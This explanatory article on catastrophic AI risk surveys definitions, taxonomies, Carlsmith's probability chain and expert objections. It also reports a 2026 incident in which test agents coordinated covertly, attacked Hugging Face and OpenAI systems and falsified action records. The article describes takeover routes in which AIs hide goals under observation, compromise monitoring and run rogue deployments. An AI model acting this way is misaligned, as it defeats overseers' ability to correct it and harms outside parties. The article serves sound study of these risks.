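# Catastrophic risk from AI: the scenarios discussed, and how they differ from gradual harms

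## What counts as a catastrophe, and which scenarios are discussed

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that the development or use of AI causes around a million deaths or a comparable loss. The million-death threshold comes from the survey of 272 experts behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and other studies use different thresholds. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential because the survivors could rebuild.

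Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such outcomes for more than two decades. The debate over how plausible the worst scenarios are intensified in September 2026, and several AI executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons, as the Associated Press reporters Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan recount in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The AI researcher Toby Walsh begins CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic after four months and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

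People in this debate often use the same word for different outcomes. Insiders quote figures for "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Survey questions can also combine different outcomes. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the same question word for word. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible and disempowerment quite likely can give the same answer as someone who thinks the opposite.

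### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes these outcomes using a form of failure-mode analysis, which in engineering means working through the ways a system can break. The paper's version is purely conceptual and estimates no probabilities, so its definitions are the useful part. It distinguishes three endpoints, which may overlap.

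Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill all or almost all humans. This slightly lower threshold includes events after which the survivors might recover.

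Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to secure a viable human future. A severe or long collapse is not necessarily irreversible, since societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and still be able to recover. Recovery would not have to bring back today's states or technologies.

The third endpoint, permanent human disempowerment, is the least familiar. People could remain numerous, healthy and even rich but lose meaningful influence over where civilisation was heading, with no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on that last condition. People delegate decisions all the time, and they keep their influence as long as they can replace the system, change its objectives or overrule it. The paper leaves open how influence has to be spread among people. This matters if a small group rules indefinitely with AI's help, leaving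 nearly everyone else without influence. Whether "humanity" has then been disempowered is partly a question of values.

The second and third endpoints are hard to establish because they require permanence. Extinction is permanent by nature, but a society that has not recovered by a given date may recover later. Evidence of damage, however severe, is therefore not enough to call a loss irreversible without a reason why recovery would remain impossible.

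The same paper writes the relation between catastrophe and existential outcome as a sum of two terms. Let C be a specified catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation in which AI plays a part, let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, to use invented numbers, the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and humanity would avoid all three endpoints in 95% of such cases, the first term is 0.5%. Two people who agree on how likely a disaster is can still differ a hundredfold about existential risk because they disagree about Q, which depends on factors such as food stocks, surviving knowledge and the ability of survivors to organise. The second term covers futures in which people lose their influence without any disaster. An estimate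 based only on disasters assumes that this term is zero, and that assumption needs a justification.

In the route through a disaster that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a hazardous process involving AI must produce real effects in the world, these must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe must follow, and preservation or recovery must also fail. The route without a disaster runs from a transfer of important decisions to AI, through the erosion of human influence, to the loss of any means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that some steps may coincide, but each needs its own argument. Evidence that an AI system can do something dangerous supports only the first step or two.

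### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent chooses an intermediate step, carries it out, looks at the result and continues, often without a person approving each step. The freedom an operator grants an agent is separate from how reliably the agent uses it, so a mediocre agent may have broad permissions while a very capable one works under close supervision.

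By September 2026, AI agents had become capable enough that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of them could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of bots linked by malicious software) and do billions of dollars in damage. CityNews cites experts who find this forecast far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Walsh judges in CNA that current models solve particular problems very well, including a famous open problem in mathematics, but are still some distance from outdoing people in every domain.

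Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. One way to create this gap is to give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as profit or clicks, for something people want but cannot measure directly. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an advanced AI, instructed to make as many paper clips as possible, turns the Earth and then parts of space into paper clip factories. The AI need not be conscious or hate anyone to do this. More resources and continued operation help with many goals, so a system might come to favour both without valuing either for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether a system behaves this way depends on its objective and the constraints around it. The argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power.

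The CityNews overview describes misaligned models as ones that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. Such behaviour is a reason to suspect misalignment, but a misaligned system under tight supervision may show none of it, and a system that isn't misaligned may exceed its permissions because someone set them carelessly.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. AI takeover is the more specific case in which AI systems themselves gain decisive power over people. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can bring about at a given time and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can understand, monitor and interrupt. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. A growing gap would not prove that control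 had failed, since the safeguards might have started with plenty of margin, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. On this view, control can become difficult before AI surpasses people at everything, a point that popular accounts miss. Even fairly limited systems can make control difficult if institutions deploy them widely and connect them to important decisions.

### How researchers sort the scenarios

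There is no agreed classification of catastrophic AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists seven earlier taxonomies of AI risks or harms, based variously on academic literature, expert workshops, recorded incidents, technical standards and government policies. Still, most schemes for the gravest risks sort them by some combination of cause, speed and who ends up with power.

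Sorting by cause has the longest history. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside divided catastrophic AI risks into four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The first two also appear, with examples, in the prompt of *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Malicious use there means that people deliberately use powerful AI to cause widespread harm, for instance by creating deadly pathogens, releasing uncontrolled agents, or running propaganda, censorship and surveillance. In an AI race, competition pushes armies and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, even if none of the competitors wants the result. Writers call this structural pressure. Organisational risks are accidents caused by poor safety practice inside the institutions that build and run AI, and rogue AIs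 are systems that escape control while pursuing goals of their own. Three years later, Sienicki and Sienicki listed four initiating mechanisms that are almost the same: harmful human use, competitive deployment, organisational failure and autonomous misalignment.

The meaning of "accident" varies between schemes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* divides risks into misuse and accidents, and counts takeover by a power-seeking, misaligned AI as an accident. In the 2023 scheme, an accident is an organisation's failure, and rogue systems are a separate category. Causes can also combine. A company that fears a rival may cut its testing short and release an agent whose goals nobody has properly checked, and a criminal may then use that agent. This case fits all four headings of the 2023 scheme, which is a reason to treat them as questions to ask about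 a scenario rather than as exclusive categories.

The scenarios also differ in speed. In the older accounts, AI systems seize control rapidly. A newer group describes gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive route to catastrophe from an accumulative one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) judges the forecasts in the gradual scenarios rather unlikely because they neglect how societies absorb and shape technology.

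Scenarios also differ in who ends up with power. It may be AI systems, a small group of people who control them, or, after a war or an engineered pandemic, nobody in particular. This difference affects which safeguards would help. Making AI systems obey their owners perfectly would help against a takeover by the AI systems themselves, but it would not stop an owner who wanted to rule everyone else.

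The broadest attempt to collect the scenarios is AIxrisks, a review of November 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), the researchers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58, each of which described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a locked-in dystopia. From these they drew 95 scenarios and grouped them into eight families:

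| What happens | Families of scenarios |
|---|---|
| AI comes to control the future | One uncontrolled system takes power; several independent systems take power; a coordinated group of AI systems takes power; people gradually hand over authority |
| A few people gain power | A totalitarian regime with AI support; growing economic inequality as AI displaces workers |
| AI magnifies human destructiveness | Dangerous inventions with fatal consequences; automated warfare |

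The review's third outcome, a locked-in dystopia, includes a regime in which a few people keep all the influence, a case that Sienicki and Sienicki leave undecided. For each family, the researchers describe a sequence of events so that experts can judge each stage separately. Co-author Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech expects this to help people notice early signs of danger.

Fewer than 2% of the screened documents met the selection criteria. A broad search always returns many off-topic documents, so this doesn't mean the rest were vague. Still, 58 is a small number for a topic with so much written about it. The researchers warn that the list is incomplete and that the number of scenarios in a family doesn't indicate how probable it is. People have written about AI takeover for a long time, and ideas that are worked on for long accumulate variants. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*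 describes control of the future by malign AI agents as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario, which is a measure of attention in the literature rather than probability.

### What reaches the public

Newspaper readers meet a shorter list. The overview in CityNews presents four scenarios: nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet.

For nuclear war, the article relies on a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers concluded that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if states built AI models into the decision chain or if models gained unauthorised access. The same report describes people using AI to plan and carry out an attack in which they create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to several places and let them spread. The article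 illustrates runaway AI, its misalignment scenario, with Bostrom's paper clips. Its internet takeover scenario is Amodei's botnet, which could attack power grids, water supplies and banks. According to the article, such a takeover might kill people without ending humanity, so it counts as a catastrophe but probably not as an existential outcome.

The newspaper list includes weapons, war and a machine that slips out of control, but it omits two scenarios found in AIxrisks: the gradual handover of authority to AI, and a regime that uses AI to entrench itself. Both are difficult to picture, and neither has a single moment when the disaster happens.

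Even the dramatic scenarios are hard to describe. Coxon, whose warning did much to start the autumn's debate, conceded that he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". One defence of this vagueness is that nobody can predict the methods of a mind much more capable than their own. Walsh, in CNA, compares this to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war, and ranks the scenario involving such a mind as the least probable of five. The defence has some merit, since a person can expect to lose to a chess master without being able to predict the moves. But it assumes that the system is already far superior and has the means to act, which sceptics doubt. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on a risk council of the AI company OpenAI, dismisses the worst-case arguments in the Associated Press overview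 as science fiction that helps the laboratories recruit. He may be right about the motive, but that does not show that the arguments are wrong.

Specialists who discuss particular dangers tend to choose ones whose mechanism they can inspect. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian account of a panel in the magazine WIRED, reports worries about AI in nuclear operations, AI help with pathogens, a temporary advantage for cyberattackers, concentrated power and lost jobs. In it, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and says that concrete technical hazards need rigorous evaluation.

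### Three gradual harms

In the scenario Walsh considers most probable, mass job losses, a flood of misinformation, political polarisation and the replacement of human relationships by artificial companions slowly undermine a society's ability to sustain itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* The scenario consists of gradual harms, which build up over years in small steps, and involves no weapon.

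AI's effects on education, evidence and propaganda contrast with the catastrophic scenarios. Students who let AI do their work may learn less. Convincing fakes can deceive people, and they also let guilty people plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to its audience. According to the continuation view, these harms mostly extend a decline that began before AI.

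Lists of AI risks differ on whether such harms belong in the same discussion as extinction. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, with a separate subdomain for "false or misleading information". Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute's *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of paths to existential catastrophe, excludes work on bias, privacy or misinformation unless that work connects them to an existential outcome. Propaganda can fall on either side of that line, since the malicious-use category also includes it, alongside engineered pathogens. A false video that makes one politician lose an election is a recoverable harm. The same technique counts towards an existential outcome only if someone shows how it would help disable the elections, courts and newspapers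 that people use to correct their mistakes, and why people could not rebuild them.

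## How a misaligned AI system could take control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He gave this definition in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures.

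In the usual account, training gives an AI system a goal that nobody intended, where "goal" means only an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards. The system behaves well while people watch it, and it gains access, money or copies of itself because these would help with almost any goal. Eventually people can no longer stop it, and many die, either in the conflict or because the system neglects what humans need.

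### A goal that nobody intended

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually trace a fault and correct it. Companies make modern AI differently, as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. A training process repeatedly adjusts trillions of numbers inside the model until the model can do things like hold a conversation. Engineers understand this process, but they don't know why the resulting numbers produce a particular reply. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, as one did a few years ago, engineers can't fix it by finding and deleting a faulty line of code.

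Training also acts on behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass a test may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to make tests pass by any means. Nobody can tell which it has learnt until it has an opportunity to cheat. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learnt to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

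For reward hacking to lead to a takeover, the unintended goal must persist across tasks and extend far enough into the future that power over people would help achieve it. A model that cheats on one test and then stops has nothing to gain from controlling a power grid. The scenario therefore stops at this step if training gives models habits instead of lasting goals, or if developers notice the fault and retrain the model. Christiano is pessimistic about retraining. According to Wiblin, he argues that penalizing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

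### Good behaviour under observation

Developers would retrain or delete a system that openly worked against them, so a misaligned system could take control only if its fault stayed hidden until it was hard to remove. The system might work out that people are testing it and behave well during the tests. Even if it didn't, developers might train away only the faults they can see. According to Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, some warning signs would probably appear, but they could easily be ambiguous, and companies would be under pressure to release powerful systems quickly.

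A system that deliberately hides its goal must reliably distinguish observation from real use, since one slip among millions of conversations could expose it. Monitoring could stop a takeover at this stage. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and other software can scan it for signs of trouble. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026) reports that Christiano said in Toronto that nobody has yet shown either this monitoring or the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones to be effective for advanced systems.

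This part of the argument is hard to test, because if a dangerous system behaves exactly like a safe one, good behaviour is no evidence of safety. Researchers can partly get around this by testing models in situations that appear unmonitored, or by studying the numbers inside the models.

### Why power serves almost any goal

Bostrom's example of an AI built to make paper clips shows why a system with a harmless goal might seek power. Money would help it buy steel, and more computers would help it plan better factories. It would make no more clips if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that and to keep copies of itself elsewhere. It also has a reason to stop its owners from giving it a better goal, because a system that cared about people would make fewer clips. Nearly the same means would be useful if the goal were proving theorems or curing cancer.

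Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) states that an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will usually gather resources, protect itself and oppose interference, since these help with nearly any aim. The paper uses "power-seeking" to describe this behaviour, not political ambition.

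An AI system's incentive to seize power depends on its chance of success. People find money useful for nearly every purpose, but most earn it rather than steal it, partly because robbery is risky and the police are stronger than they are. Similarly, while people can still catch and delete an AI system, doing its job well may be its best way to get more computers. A system that behaves well today may therefore do so only because an attempt to seize power would fail.

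Limited goals also weaken the argument. A system that has to make a hundred paper clips gains little from a second factory. Bostrom replies that it might keep using resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly. This assumes that the system would consider even the smallest doubt worth more effort, and designers could try to prevent that.

### When people can no longer stop it

Switching off one computer is easy. People would lose the option of switching off an AI system only if it ran in places they could not reach, if they depended on it so heavily that they dared not turn it off, or if it could defeat them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, in his second lecture, listed cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons, and the takeover of robots and other infrastructure as possible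 means of taking control. If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He added that refusing to use such systems would also be risky while rivals used them.

The main obstacle to a takeover is that AI systems physically depend on people, who operate the power stations and chip factories these systems need. Replacing those people with robots would take a great deal of construction, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect such changes to take decades. Defenders would also have their own AI systems, but these would help only if they were trustworthy.

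The AI system also has to decide when to act. If it acts too early, it fails and alerts everyone, but if it waits, its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different goals. A misaligned system might therefore try to take control even when it is unlikely to succeed. People could survive a failed attempt and would then be warned of the danger.

### How people would die

A takeover could kill people through conflict, if they resist and the AI systems use force, or through neglect, if the systems use land, energy or water for their own purposes and let farming or the climate fail. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards because humans could no longer maintain a habitable environment.

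Humans could lose power without dying on this scale, because the systems might still need human labour or might need little effort to leave people alone. Soares thinks that building an AI that beats the best human at every mental task would most likely kill literally everyone. Christiano makes a weaker claim. He would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died, so the outcome would be at least what the previous section called permanent disempowerment.

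### Many agents instead of one

Older accounts often feature a single brilliant AI system. Ajeya Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes a route that requires only that many capable agents work together. Cotra helped investigate the July 2026 attack described below, and the essay gives her personal view.

In one scenario, a group of AI agents inside an AI company sets up a rogue deployment, meaning they keep running covertly on the company's computers for their own purposes. They compromise the monitoring that could expose them. When the company develops more capable models, the agents recruit them, and the new models hide and expand the operation further. As staff hand over more work, the group gains control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and armies may depend fully on these systems, which would allow the group to seize military power.

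No single agent has to be exceptionally intelligent, because the group can divide the work and keep its knowledge after individual agents stop running. But the agents do have to find one another, agree on an aim and keep it as members change, and each additional agent might refuse or expose the others. Newer models must also join, though their training may have given them other goals. The company must also keep delegating work without noticing the group. In August 2026 Cotra expected that agents would probably be capable of the covert deployment, the first step, within six months. She calls the spiral from there to a takeover plausible.

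### Carlsmith's calculation

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a chain much like this one. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Result if this premise were certain |
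|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
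| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%, and halving the probability of any premise halves it. Someone who thinks the July incident suggests that alignment is harder than it looked might double the third premise to 80%, which gives 10.3%. Lowering that premise to 10% gives 1.3%. A reader who thinks the AI industry has already settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, leaving the others at their original values, which gives 9.9%.

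Small disagreements about each premise can also produce a large disagreement about the overall probability. If every premise had a 90% probability, the result would be 53%. If every premise had a 50% probability, the result would be under 2%, a thirtyfold difference.

A known weakness of the method is that people tend to judge each step separately and forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. If flawed systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, humanity is already doing badly, so the chance of worse should be higher than it seems from today. Cautious figures at each of many steps can then make the product too low. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

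### Three degrees of loss of control

Evidence about loss of control over AI systems is hard to weigh when the term covers everything from a nuisance to extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, extracts 12 concrete scenarios and compares them by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). It uses this comparison to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

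A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US agencies would call a national event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and the standard example is human extinction.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) say the scale's boundaries are inexact, and they left human disempowerment out of the study because its nature is uncertain. A takeover that left everyone alive but without influence therefore has no obvious place on the scale, although it would be as permanent as extinction.

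The report also introduces a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission for a single malfunction to trigger a bounded or strict loss of control. The malfunction could be misalignment or an ordinary software fault. A society could enter this state without any visible incident, so a lack of incidents would not show that it was safe.

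### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a program with a known weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research. Roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

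METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. But they had read about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

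Some details closely resemble the takeover scenario. In some cases, agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group's benefit. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, though the falsifications it found were small tests. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or wrong, then joined it anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part, but some agents declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

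This was a deviation on Apollo's scale. Christiano describes the damage from this and similar events as "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access by 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

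The attack is good evidence that current agents can pursue an unintended aim for days, cooperate without permission and tamper with records. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded similarly to a takeover attempt. The main differences he sees are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Cotra writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. This fraction is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the remaining part is.

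OpenAI ran the agents in this test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach. These self-reported figures suggest that ordinary precautions help a great deal, but the company had such precautions and did not apply them here. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, including activity on a message board that one of its teams noticed in late May.

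Outside investigators could check only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events around the attack, essentially from 7 to 13 July. They could not query the main model involved, and there was so much text that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They were not asked to assess whether the agents that carried out the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

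### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. They were also deviations, and they show that a mistake in setting up a test can harm outsiders. On their own they are poor evidence of misalignment, because an agent that attacks the wrong target in a badly configured test may be doing what it understood its task to be.

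In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package, according to Antena 3. Many other programs may rely on such a package, so a similar attack outside a test could spread widely. The attempt shows at most that an agent may deviate from its intended behavior and try something harmful. Estimating the danger would also require knowing how often such attempts occur and what instructions the agent had received.

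None of the three cases came near a bounded loss of control. But Apollo's scale grades events by the harm they do and hardly measures how close they came to something worse. An attack that people contained in days could have been much harder to contain if the agents had tried to hide.

### The October 2026 review of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the research more systematically, selecting 19 empirical studies on eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They counted a study as speculative if it was rated insufficient on any of these criteria.

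The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it doesn't mean the risk is small. Six properties received it: strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries a wrongly learnt goal into new situations. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The evidence on autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running unaided, was speculative because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions.

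Situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. It matters for the takeover scenario because a system that hides its goals must know when people are testing it. More generous scoring could shift the rating to weakly plausible, while strict scoring makes it highly implausible.

No study scored highly on whether its findings hold in the real world. The researchers point out that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since nobody can responsibly let a system escape to see whether it would. They also favoured influential studies, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results, so the literature as a whole may be weaker than their sample.

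The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, a year before the July attack. The attack was not staged and took place on real networks, so it partly fills the gap that the review identifies. It cannot replace a controlled study, because so many things went wrong at once that it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

### The warnings and the objections

In September, Dario Amodei warned that AI could take over the internet in six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A takeover that people could reverse at great cost would be a bounded loss of control on Apollo's scale.

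In 2019 Christiano described a slower failure, in which AI steers an economy towards measurable proxies. Later, in Toronto, he told his audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He would put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects them to go more slowly, but still calls the risk exceptionally high. He also said that he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion.

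His estimates are lower than the headlines suggest. In September he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A 15% chance is very high for such a disaster, although it means the disaster probably won't happen within three years. His remark that most people in the room would most likely die of an AI accident implies a higher probability. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so an AI accident would need a lifetime probability of about one in five to be a more likely cause of death than cancer.

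Paul Christiano's short timescale depends on AI speeding up AI research. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he calls it "quite likely" that people would lose control at some point during such a rapid acceleration. He argues that slowing down midway would have significant downsides, partly because the laboratories' security is too weak to keep others from stealing the systems or the methods behind them. He puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, and describes his data as low-confidence. Someone who doubts the acceleration can reject his dates and still accept the rest of what he says about misalignment.

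Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects the premise as well as the dates. In the 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so AI, which never had to compete for survival, has no reason to want power. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence requires no such drive, because a system may seek power as a means to another goal. The July agents fit that reply, because they gathered credentials without any evolved instinct. They even ended their own runs to help the group, which runs against a survival instinct, but they still weren't harmless. LeCun is right, though, that nobody has shown that a current system wants power for its own sake or on a large scale.

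He also doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence at all. If he is right, the chain of events would never start. Christiano offers mathematics as a counterexample, saying that AI achieved more there in October 2026 than the field had in the previous decade. He concedes that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, so the success may not carry over.

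Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who thinks that such scenarios help the laboratories recruit, told the Associated Press that the worst-case arguments "just don’t really hold water". However, the evidence from July does not come only from OpenAI. METR also investigated, and it took no payment, although it accepted free computing credits. His scepticism is more persuasive about the later steps, since defeating every government would be far harder than carrying out an attack that a security team could end.

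The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he had earlier argued that AI 2027, a widely read takeover story, relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. The criticism is fair, because each vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Carlsmith's method avoids this problem by assigning a probability to every step. Marcus's doubt about extinction also doesn't rule out a takeover that most people survive.

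The companies hold much of the information that could settle these disputes. Christiano said in Toronto that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

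## How an economy run by AI could pursue the wrong goals

An economy could produce outcomes that almost nobody wants even if no AI system rebelled against its owner. In this scenario, firms, police forces and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and each system becomes very good at improving the number its owner watches, such as profit, clicks or reported crime. These numbers are only proxies for what people want. The harm comes from pursuing them far more effectively than before, and from competition, which puts anyone who slows down at a disadvantage.

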